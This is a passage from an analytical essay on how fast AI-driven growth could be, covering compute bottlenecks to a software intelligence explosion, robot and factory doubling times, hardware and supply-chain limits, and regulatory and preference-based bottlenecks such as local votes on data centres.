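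Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, where he withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone but added that such demanding milestones might take longer to reach. That seems right, because the definition requires somebody to have already solved the weak tasks, which removes them from the later steps. Since then, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast, has come to expect an early milestone sooner. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one update.

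Both sides agree that computing power could still be a limit. Greenblatt thinks that much better judgement and flawless programming could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. He reasons that the best employees of an AI company use it perhaps 10 times better than the median employee, so an AI that was ahead of the best employees by two such gaps might use it another 100 times better. This extrapolates well beyond anything measured, and TasteVal's factor of 2.3 is far smaller.

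Another reply to Newman uses the example of a company with the same chips as OpenAI but researchers who think 100 times slower. The company would surely progress much more slowly, so on this argument faster researchers should speed up progress by a similar amount. That doesn't follow if σ is low. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, making researchers 100 times slower cuts the pace of progress by a factor of about 50, while making them 100 times faster does not quite double it.

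The table applies Davidson's limits to the forecast's own figures to show how much the limits matter. It holds each speed-up constant during its step and caps it at the limit.

| σ between labour and computing power | Greatest possible speed-up | Total time for the three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | About 6 times | About 20 years |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 4.4 years |
| 1 or more | No limit | 1.8 years |

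A fairly small difference in σ changes the result from two years to twenty. Companies would buy more chips in the meantime, so the twenty-year figure is not a realistic forecast. But progress would then depend on how fast people can make chips, and the explosion would no longer come from software alone.

### Other shortages in AI research

Computing power for experiments is one of several inputs that might run short. Cunningham and colleagues also consider human judgement, data, and computing power for training models and for running automated researchers. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

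They expect this to produce "growth spurts". Suppose developing a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times more efficient almost doubles overall efficiency, but then progress stalls until AI can improve the other process. Some processes are also close to their limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

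Cunningham and colleagues then estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without extra people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that doubling research effort eventually roughly doubles efficiency. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least about 15 per cent.

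The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a rise of roughly 16 points on the index, which is an average of 9 per cent per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high because it relies on self-reports. But the average would not show a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the current figure would be 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is probably getting stronger.

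*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement that such calculations usually combine. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much it gets done per unit of computing power on those tasks. Ordinary growth models imply that enough first-year students could replace a brilliant researcher, which Tadepalli finds implausible. In his model, an intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, because the tasks that only people can do limit progress when efficiency alone improves, and improving capability alone spreads the same computing power thinly over more tasks.

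He expresses each as a rate of return that has to exceed 1. Above that level, doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles what that kind of improvement contributes. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it cannot settle the argument between Davidson and the sceptics. Judging by his results, though, automating more research tasks may matter less than getting more work from each chip.

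### Whether a better algorithm is a redesign

An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computing power is process redesign in the sense that it reduces the need for something scarce, just as the machine-wound coil reduces the need for winders. This kind of redesign is unusually easy to carry out, because the AI can write and test the code on chips it already controls, and the company can use the algorithm in the next model without rebuilding anything.

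How much this loosens the constraint depends on whether useful experiments can stay small. If researchers can learn enough from models of a fixed ability, each gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments, just as extra chips would. If they have to experiment close to the frontier, the benefit disappears. More efficient code reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but it also improves the frontier model, so the next experiments have to be more ambitious. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithmic progress cancels out in this case, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can run no more frontier experiments than before.

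According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but only small gains when they use little. Researchers who tested it only on small models might have underrated it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training algorithms have become about 2.5 times more efficient each year at the frontier but only 1.5 times at small scale. Small experiments are still informative, so σ near zero looks too pessimistic, but treating every efficiency gain as equivalent to more chips is too optimistic.

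Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite computing bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. An explosion here means that better software achieves as much within a year as 100,000 times more training computation would. Smaller gains are more likely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

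Such a burst would be a fast capability takeoff, but it would not make the AI self-sufficient. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, chip technology, or chip production. Better algorithms belong to the software loop and can postpone the need for more chips, perhaps for several years' worth of progress. They cannot increase the number of chips, so a company that has used up the gains from software still has to wait for somebody to build chip factories.

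## How fast machines could build more machines

A chip factory depends on power stations, mines and specialised machines, which also have to be built. If AI could do all the thinking this requires and robots could do all the manual work, the economy could grow only as fast as its machines could make more machines.

### The doubling time of an industry

The *doubling time* of a self-expanding industry is how long its factories, robots, mines and power plants need to produce their own equal. A simple version of the calculation is:

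growth = s × a − d

doubling time = 0.69 / growth

Here *a* is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of equipment, *s* is the share of output that goes into new equipment, and *d* is the share of equipment that wears out each year. The number 0.69 is approximately the natural logarithm of 2. The formula assumes that new machines start working immediately.

American manufacturing provides a realistic value for a. Forethought reports that it produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (a misprint turns both into billions), which makes a about 0.48. If 8 per cent of the equipment wears out each year, a figure chosen for illustration, the results are:

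| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Owners reinvest everything | 40% | 1.7 years |
| Owners reinvest half | 16% | 4.3 years |
| Owners reinvest a quarter | 4% | 17 years |
| Owners reinvest everything and each machine produces twice as much | 88% | 9 months |

Halving investment more than doubles the doubling time, because owners have to replace worn-out machines before they can increase the total. The example is crude because manufacturers also make things other than machines, such as crisps and medicines, and they depend on mines, builders and power stations, which the figures don't include.

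### Forethought's robot factories

Forethought expects fully automated factories to take over once AI-directed human labour reaches its limits. It estimates their first doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

One Forethought estimate of the doubling time uses the manufacturing figures above. Dividing capital by yearly output gives about two years, a little longer than in the table because this ignores what the new machines produce in the meantime. Forethought then assumes that AI would make the factories two to four times as productive, and that running them day and night would more than offset the labour costs left out of the calculation. These assumptions bring the doubling time down to roughly a year or less.

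The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours at twice the pace would earn $240,000 a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But robots multiplying that fast would need new factories, which cost much more than renting space in old ones, so the estimate rises to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

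Forethought rightly puts less weight on the second estimate, which values a robot's work at today's wages. Those wages would fall as robots became plentiful relative to the machines and materials they work with. Forethought's main text puts the first doubling at around a year, but an appendix concludes that it would probably take "a few years". For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years.

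The doubling time should then shrink, because manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. Forethought guesses from other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before robots became half as expensive. Robots that cost half as much can multiply twice as fast. Across the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings. At that rate, if the doubling time starts at one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots would rise 512-fold in a little over five years. The same growth would take two years if costs halved after every doubling, and seven years if they halved after every five.

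Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, perhaps through nanotechnology (tiny machines that can build a very wide range of structures). It cites fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. This is weak evidence about industry, because rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while the machines would have to make computer chips from sand.

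The estimates leave out raw materials. They also assume that the factories and infrastructure behind the robots get cheaper as quickly as the robots do, and Forethought warns that any equipment that improves more slowly could hold back the rest. In reply to a reader, Forethought guessed that materials would not be the limit, because efficiency, substitutes and better mining have always overcome shortages. But those shortages occurred in an economy that took decades to double, which left much more time to find substitutes.

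### Today's methods with robots instead of workers

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series on the forum LessWrong, covers many more of these inputs. He uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Steelmakers need machinery, for example, and machine makers need steel. He combines these tables with data on each industry's equipment to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. He assumes that robots and computers replace every worker but that production methods otherwise stay the same.

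The table gives his doubling times in years. Each row adds something to the row above.

| What the calculation includes | Machines run as much as today | Machines run round the clock, with normal maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Time to build and install equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 |
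| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The price of robots makes little difference, because Binder assumes that a humanoid costs $30,000 and does about $260,000 of work a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the 1.2 years in the second row would rise only to 2.1.

Energy is a bigger problem. Producing enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's remaining oil. If the economy ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage instead, the 0.9 years in the second row would rise to 1.5 years. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little, and Binder agreed, so the true figure for today's solar technology is probably higher.

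These calculations describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Machinery makes up about 17 per cent of its output, compared with 1 per cent in the United States today. Binder therefore models the transition separately, with people's consumption held at its present level. In this model, energy production is the slowest essential industry to expand, taking roughly four years to double after full automation and about two more to double again.

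If total output grew as fast as energy, this would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the economy could be many times larger within a decade.

The four years begin only when machines can do all the work. Binder argues that an economist's forecast of slow growth is "implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen", but the economist could also be predicting that it will happen late. Binder's calculation is a good answer to anyone who thinks steel and concrete would limit a fully automated economy to 3 per cent growth a year, but it doesn't estimate when full automation will arrive.

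### How much redesign adds

Putting robots into existing factories is drop-in automation on the largest possible scale. But today's factories suit human workers, who are expensive and have physical needs such as seating. Binder next asks how much faster the economy could grow if its owners redesigned production using only current or past methods.

| Production methods | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Today's methods, with machines replacing workers | 12 months |
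| The same without offices, drivers' cabs, payroll departments and the like | 9 months |
| Also with better management, cheaper short-lived machines and less machinery per robot worker | 6.5 months |
| With old methods brought back where they need less machinery | 4.5 to 5 months |

Binder's central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months, about half what it would be with today's methods. Over five years, an industry that doubles every twelve months grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold.

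Old methods help because engineers have spent seventy years replacing workers with machinery. This raised output per worker but also meant each tonne of steel required more equipment. If robot labour is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery may be a better model than a modern one with five workers and a lot of machinery. Binder is most confident about removing the offices, and much less sure how far manufacturers could cut the cost of machines by making them less durable.

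Redesign helps less and less if construction still takes time. In a simplified version of Binder's model, each dollar of equipment produces a dollars of new equipment a year, which starts work L years later. Growth is then the solution of

growth = a × e^(−growth × L)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose L is half a year. If a is 1, the industry doubles in about 12 months, compared with 8 if new equipment could start work immediately. If a is 10, it doubles in 3.1 months, compared with less than one. Making the machines ten times as productive therefore speeds up growth by a factor of less than four. Robot crews could shorten L by working at night, but concrete still has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs time before most of its chips work.

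Binder also considers new technology, starting with energy. Today's solar farms have to last about 25 years, so they contain a lot of glass, metal and protective material. An economy that doubles every few months could use flimsy panels that last one year. Binder calculates that a power system built from such panels could double in ten days to a month, even counting the factories that make it and the time spent moving materials. The design relies on perovskite solar cells, which nobody yet makes at anywhere near the necessary scale. The panels would also use up the known reserves of caesium after a few doublings of the world's power supply, though Binder thinks designs without it should be possible.

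A power system that doubles in weeks would not make the rest of the economy grow as fast. When Binder sets the cost of energy to zero in his model of today's industry, the doubling time falls only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel become the bottleneck. He thinks production of robots, vehicles and chips may be even harder to speed up, since it requires long supply chains and advanced manufacturing.

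### Whether robots could do the manual work

All of these doubling times assume that robots can replace manual workers. Binder thinks advanced AI could easily fix what is wrong with today's robots, but Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that intelligence would solve only part of the problem.

One difficulty is that there is far less data on robots handling objects than there is text for training language models. Collecting more is slow because robots have to attempt tasks in real time, and failed attempts can break things. Google once had a group of robot arms practise around the clock, but it closed the project. Simulations may help more with planning and coarse movements than with fine control.

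More data cannot make robot hands stronger or more sensitive to touch. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 can lift 9 kilograms with one hand, and the Shadow hand, which its maker advertises as the most advanced five-fingered robotic hand, can lift 4. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while Inference Magazine's two examples of robot hands have 17 and 94 sensors. Researchers are working on artificial skin and muscles. AI could suggest better materials and layouts for them, but someone would still have to build each version and test whether it survives a month of hard use.

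A reader replied that AI could operate robots by remote control, as people already do. People learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours, so an AI that was much worse at this would hardly be superhuman. This answers the data problem well, but even a perfect operator could not make the Shadow hand lift 20 kilograms.

Robots may not need humanlike hands. A machine can have a welding torch bolted to its arm, and a factory can deliver every part in the same position. A large share of the work in heavy industry is planning, record-keeping or operating vehicles and cranes, which AI could do with suitable sensors and controls. The hardest jobs to automate are probably handling floppy things such as cables and making repairs by feel in cramped spaces.

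For a while, people could keep doing the jobs that robot hands do poorly. If machines did nine-tenths of the work in construction, today's builders could support an industry ten times as large. Growth would then stop after three or four doublings unless engineers had improved the robots or redesigned the work to avoid those jobs by then. AI would not be self-sufficient during that time, but the economy could already have changed enormously.

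### New shortages in the supply chain

Rapid growth can also cause shortages of things that used to be plentiful. A factory that makes a few hundred robots a year can buy its parts from existing suppliers, but one that makes a million may need more of some part than the whole world produces.

For humanoid robots, that part is probably the *reducer*, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière estimate that a fairly simple humanoid needs reducers of two designs, six planetary and four cycloidal. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal ones each year. If all of them went into humanoids, manufacturers could build 500,000 robots a year, about thirty times as many as in 2025. More dexterous hands would need many more reducers. By contrast, a million humanoids would use less than 0.1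 per cent of the world's cameras.

This bottleneck looks temporary because people know how to remove it quickly. Reducers must be made precisely, but their makers don't need the clean rooms of a chip factory. Denain and Rivière think output could rise ten- to thirtyfold by 2030 if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Another part would then limit robot production, perhaps motors, torque sensors or the screws that move the limbs.

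Shortages of advanced chips may be much harder to fix. A commenter on Binder's series thought they could well be the main obstacle to doubling the world's equipment every year. Binder replied that chip production makes up only a small part of the necessary capital, so the economy could compensate for long delays by building more chip factories. But he conceded that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry. This matters because the tables measure inputs in dollars, and lithography machines, which print the patterns on advanced chips, may be a small expense for the economy but still take years to supply in large numbers.

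### Robot and chip production in 2026

Annual output of humanoid robots is doubling about every seven months, if Counterpoint Research's forecast for 2026 is right. Denain and Rivière put output at roughly 16,000 in 2025. Counterpoint's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 and forecasts over 50,000 for the year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter alone, about as many as in all of 2025.

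Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary a lot. For the first half of 2026, Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's worldwide figure of nearly 25,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports an industry body's count of more than 40,000 for China alone. IDC and the industry body presumably define humanoids differently.

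Few of these robots are used in manufacturing. IDC (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent and warehouses and logistics for 5 per cent, which together would be about 4,000 robots. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are still only half as efficient as people. It also reports that China made 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, compared with 12,800 humanoids. Most of the industrial robots are fixed machines that do one job.

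A doubling time of seven months for humanoid robots is weak evidence that a whole economy could double that fast, because their makers buy motors, batteries and cameras from vastly larger industries. The world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, so it also doubles about every seven months. Part of this growth comes from better chips, and part presumably comes from chip makers moving existing capacity over to AI. A small industry can grow by taking resources from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

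### What money can and cannot speed up

Money and urgent demand together have often made factories expand faster. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Production of artillery shells in the United States and Europe was flat until the war in Ukraine, then grew about 1.7-fold a year. In the cases most like robotics, Denain and Rivière find that a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They estimate that a similar surge would let makers of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots double output every 10 to 16 months.

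Factories can also be built or converted quickly. Tesla's Shanghai factory produced its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking, and Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. A comparable new factory outside China usually takes two years or more. Western companies have plenty of money, so the difference must have other causes, such as how close suppliers are.

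Paying more could speed up the supply of power for data centres. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts electricity generation at about 7 per cent of a data centre's cost, so a company could pay double for gas turbines to get them sooner and add only about 7 per cent to the cost of the whole project. For 100 gigawatts of capacity, the extra payment would be $100 billion, or about twenty years of turbine makers' investment at the current rate. Turbine makers would still need time to build new factories, and they might hesitate if they doubted that demand would last.

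Spending more has barely shortened other delays. Even with wartime urgency and huge government spending, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. AI companies, among the richest customers in the world, have not been able to escape the chip shortage at TSMC by paying more.

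## Bottlenecks that law and human preference keep in place

People who live near a proposed data centre can stop a company from building it, even if the company has all the turbines and chips it wants. Their refusal is a *chosen* bottleneck, one that would end if the people responsible decided differently. An *unavoidable* bottleneck, such as the time concrete needs to harden, would remain even if everyone wanted it gone.

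Many delays are only partly due to law. A trial of an osteoporosis drug takes years because few patients break a bone in any one year, and no regulator can change that. The rule that companies can't sell the drug until the trial is over is a choice, though probably a sensible one for most drugs.

Chosen bottlenecks differ in what people withhold:

| Kind | What people withhold | Example | What could end it |
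|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Leave to do something that is technically possible | A council refuses to let anyone build flats | New rules, or a move to a place with different rules |
| Preference for human work | Their custom, unless a person does the job | Concert-goers insist on a live violinist | A change in taste |
| Reduced supply or demand | Extra work or extra spending | A well-paid electrician retires at 35 | Machines that do the work, or new things worth buying |

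The claim that bottlenecks are temporary is weaker for these bottlenecks than for others. Better technology tends to ease an unavoidable bottleneck eventually, but a council may keep refusing to approve new flats however cheap they become to build, or it may start approving them within a week.

### Four sectors that policy holds back

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado asks whether AI might change everything except the economy. Computers and the internet transformed daily life, yet American productivity grew unusually slowly in the smartphone era. He attributes the slow growth to four large sectors whose main obstacles are political.

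In housing, land-use rules drive up costs in big cities, and estate agents were still taking nearly 6 per cent of most sale prices despite the internet. Anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a pipeline or a transmission line faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for fifty years. In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry. Dourado expects AI to flood the media, where nobody needs a permit, but media make up only about 2 per cent of world output. He concludes that without political reform, stagnation will continue however good AI becomes.

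That conclusion is too strong. Suppose his four sectors earn 40 per cent of national income (an illustrative figure) and never improve, while productivity everywhere else becomes unlimited. Output would then be 2.5 times as large if σ is 0.5, and 1.5 times as large if σ is 0.3, according to the earlier formula for unlimited productivity. That increase, spread over twenty years, would add between 2 and 5 percentage points to annual growth. Four blocked sectors could therefore prevent lasting explosive growth without causing stagnation.

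In *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replies that the unblocked sectors might be enough to speed up growth. If the semiconductor industry grew by 30 per cent a year, it could become the main source of faster growth by around 2040. But this requires people to keep spending more on chips as chips get cheaper. In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy instead expects the sectors that AI improves freely to become cheap and shrink to a small share of GDP. Computers' share of income has fallen since the dot-com boom, which supports his view.

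### A late and sudden effect

Other commenters accept Dourado's economics but find it alarming because AI could become dangerous while output stayed on trend, as in Yudkowsky's forecast. One stresses that his argument is a reason to expect less economic disruption before AI becomes dangerous, not less danger.

Whether *output* would also jump depends on how many authorities have to change their rules. A single national regulator could clear a backlog of AI-designed drugs within a few years, but thousands of councils decide whether housing gets built. Suppose a thousand towns block new flats, and each changes its rules at some random point over thirty years. Any one town might have a sudden building boom, but only about 33 towns a year would start one, so national output would rise gradually over those three decades.

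### How far regulation could slow growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assess nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as world output at least 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year. They consider it "unlikely" that regulation would prevent such growth.

Governments could try to slow AI by restricting the training of large models, forbidding AI to do certain work without human supervision, for instance in hospitals and courtrooms, or using copyright law to keep data away from developers. Restricting training may be feasible while it needs huge data centres, which are easy to find, but it gets harder as chips and algorithms improve. Besiroglu says in his debate with Clancy that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60 per cent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million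 today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and enforcing a limit would require watching almost everyone.

This is a good argument against relying on limits to training, but a weak one against the other rules. A court that wants human judges doesn't have to search anyone's computer, because it can ignore rulings by machines. A planning department can easily see a new block of flats. Most of the permissions in Dourado's four sectors concern visible things like these, and cheaper AI doesn't make them harder to enforce.

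Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that the rewards would be too large to resist, since AI might multiply output many times. Besiroglu adds that if human labour loses most of its value, workers could lose political influence, and the people who profit from AI may shape the rules. AI could also suppress protests, and companies could put data centres far from cities, where they are harder to sabotage.

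Clancy objects that these political theories are circular. If bottlenecks keep AI from becoming very powerful in the economy, it won't create the rewards or the political upheaval that would remove them. This objection is strong for regulation that already limits AI's usefulness. It matters less if AI first becomes very profitable in unregulated sectors, because those profits could pay for lobbying in regulated ones. Clancy also expects AI to intensify contests that produce nothing, such as those between political parties, lobbyists and owners of rival patents.

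### A taste for human work

People still pay to watch chess champions, even though any good program could beat them. They may likewise prefer human therapists, teachers and performers. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards the company of other people as AI makes other things cheap. But Erdil and Besiroglu consider such preferences "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth.

They suppose that people value a fraction f of today's tasks only when a human does them, and that AI makes everything else unlimited. If all the displaced workers move to the human-only tasks and do them equally well, output rises by a factor of

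(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

If nobody moves, the power is σ/(1 − σ), as in the earlier formula. With σ at one-third, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, the gains are:

| Share of tasks reserved for people | Everyone moves to them | Nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 times | 4.5 times |
| 10% | 32 times | 3.2 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 2 times |

Even the eightfold gain would have to arrive within about eight years to produce 30 per cent annual growth, and the twofold gain within less than three. Erdil and Besiroglu think that 5 to 10 per cent of tasks and a σ of 0.7 are more realistic. With those values, output would rise by a factor of thousands if all workers moved to those tasks.

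Much therefore depends on whether people can change jobs. A former accountant might retrain as a teaching assistant, which would help parents who want human teachers. But extra workers can't relieve a legal bottleneck. If the council forbids more houses on a piece of land, ten times as many builders still can't add one. This makes a bottleneck caused by a preference for human work easier to relieve than one caused by a missing permit, at least until everyone who can do the work is already doing it.

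A taste for human services also has less effect on takeoff in the physical sense. Erdil and Besiroglu, like Karnofsky, point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if this taste held GDP down.

### Working less and wanting less

People might also respond to great wealth by working fewer hours. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, estimates about a 30 per cent chance that world output will grow by more than 30 per cent a year for over a decade, beginning before 2100. An economist who reviewed the report thought the chance was close to zero, even with AI that could do every human task, but gave roughly a 20 per cent chance to explosive growth in *productivity*, meaning output relative to inputs.

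The difference arises because people have worked less as they have become richer. Suppose productivity grows by 30 per cent a year and only a third of that growth reaches wages. Pay would still double about every seven years, so someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much by 35 and might retire. Others might work fifteen hours a week or take every second year off. If people reduced their work and investment as fast as productivity rose, output would not grow.

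Shorter working hours alone could hardly cancel growth of 30 per cent a year. Ten years of such growth multiplies output nearly fourteenfold, so a 40-hour week would have to shrink to less than three hours to offset it. If the week shrank to fifteen hours over the decade and output were proportional to hours worked, growth would still average about 18 per cent a year. Shorter hours matter more while people are doing the scarce tasks. If electricians are the bottleneck and work a quarter fewer hours, the cap on total output also falls by a quarter.

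Davidson replied that human hours stop mattering once machines do the work. The reviewer accepted this in principle but argued that people's preferences could still be a bottleneck. A family can use only so many robot servants, so people might choose to own fewer machines. They might also buy things that are valuable because they are slow to make, such as suits from hand-spun yarn, which would lower average productivity growth.

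Davidson answered that poor people have many unmet needs. Average world income was about a sixth of the American level, so closing that gap alone could raise output sixfold. People might also want enormous numbers of robots for medical research, and governments might want them for military advantage. The reviewer agreed that demand for better health may have no natural limit.

Growth also doesn't require everyone to keep investing. In the earlier figures for American manufacturing, equipment grows by 40 per cent a year if owners reinvest everything and by 4 per cent if they reinvest a quarter. If each kind of owner starts with half of the machines, then after ten years those who reinvest everything own 95 per cent of the machines, and the total has grown fifteenfold. Growth could therefore continue even if most people lost interest in getting richer, unless they also taxed or restricted the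 rest. The reviewer's objection works well against forecasts of household consumption, but it is a weak reason to doubt that an industry will grow when a few firms or governments want to expand it.

### Adding up the doubts

Clancy worries about bottlenecks accumulating, and small risks can add up to a large one. If nine objections each had an independent 10 per cent chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one did. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections aren't independent. Very capable AI would help with many bottlenecks at once, so if one turns out to be easy, the others probably will too. They call each of the nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but still put its probability this century at only about even, given AI that can do nearly all human tasks.

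Davidson thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that some bottleneck he hasn't anticipated will prevent explosive growth. He thinks such a bottleneck would probably take effect only after growth had passed 5 per cent a year, since large countries have already grown faster than that. But one of them, China, grew largely by adopting what richer countries already had, so its growth is doubtful evidence about the obstacles those countries would face.

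### The votes on data centres

In November 2026, communities in the United States voted on measures to restrict data centre construction, and opponents of data centres won nearly all of these votes. They were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These measures restrict the growth of AI itself, while the rules in Dourado's four sectors restrict only its uses. They are strong evidence that local opposition can win, but weak evidence that it will limit the national supply of computing power. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results don't show how a typical town would vote. A company that loses in one town can also try another.

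Relocating is probably the easiest way for the industry to avoid local obstacles. A data centre can serve customers hundreds of miles away, whereas a home has to be near its occupant's work. But each move takes time, and the new site needs a grid connection. If that requires a long transmission line, the company may face objections from every county along the route.

The complaints are fairly specific, so better design could also help. AI might find ways to cool chips with less water, or plan a cleaner power supply that doesn't raise local bills. Companies could share the gains with residents. For a $10 billion data centre near a town of 5,000 households, 1 per cent of the cost would come to $20,000 per household. Such offers may fail if residents distrust the company or dislike AI itself.

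Persuasion looks less promising. AI can write planning applications and answer objections in minutes, but opponents can also use it to write more objections. A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* calls language models "symmetric weapons" for this reason, and adds that existing institutions favour people who want to stop things. The extra paperwork could lengthen the queue if human officials still have to read it.

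Public demand for what AI produces may do more to change the rules than arguments written by AI. Another commenter recalls a prediction that the public would force the FDA to change quickly once AI had designed cures for conditions such as obesity. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI research could give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life, which would matter to voters far more than a rise in GDP. Some patients might buy a drug abroad before the FDA approves it, as in Davidson's cancer example. Housing lacks this pressure from voters because the people who would move into new flats usually can't vote in the town that blocks construction.

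### Rivalry between countries

Governments may override local objections if they fear another country will get ahead. Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its lead by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans.

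This is good evidence that one country can't easily keep a valuable technology from others, but much weaker evidence that a country can't restrict its own use of one, as planning rules and medical licences do. Erdil and Besiroglu's other comparison is closer to this case. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has failed to stop the spread of weapons, more than it resembles the regulation of nuclear power. They expect this because AI offers both a military advantage and far more economic value than nuclear power.

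The comparison probably fits some uses of AI better than others. Data centres, chips and drones directly affect military strength, so governments have a stronger reason to permit them than to permit flats or concerts. A LessWrong commenter suggests that if well-governed countries such as Singapore could overtake larger, worse-governed ones, every government would come under pressure to improve its rules, but adds that the United States and China may be too large for this to threaten them. Rivalry between those two could therefore speed up data centre construction while leaving their housing rules mostly unchanged.
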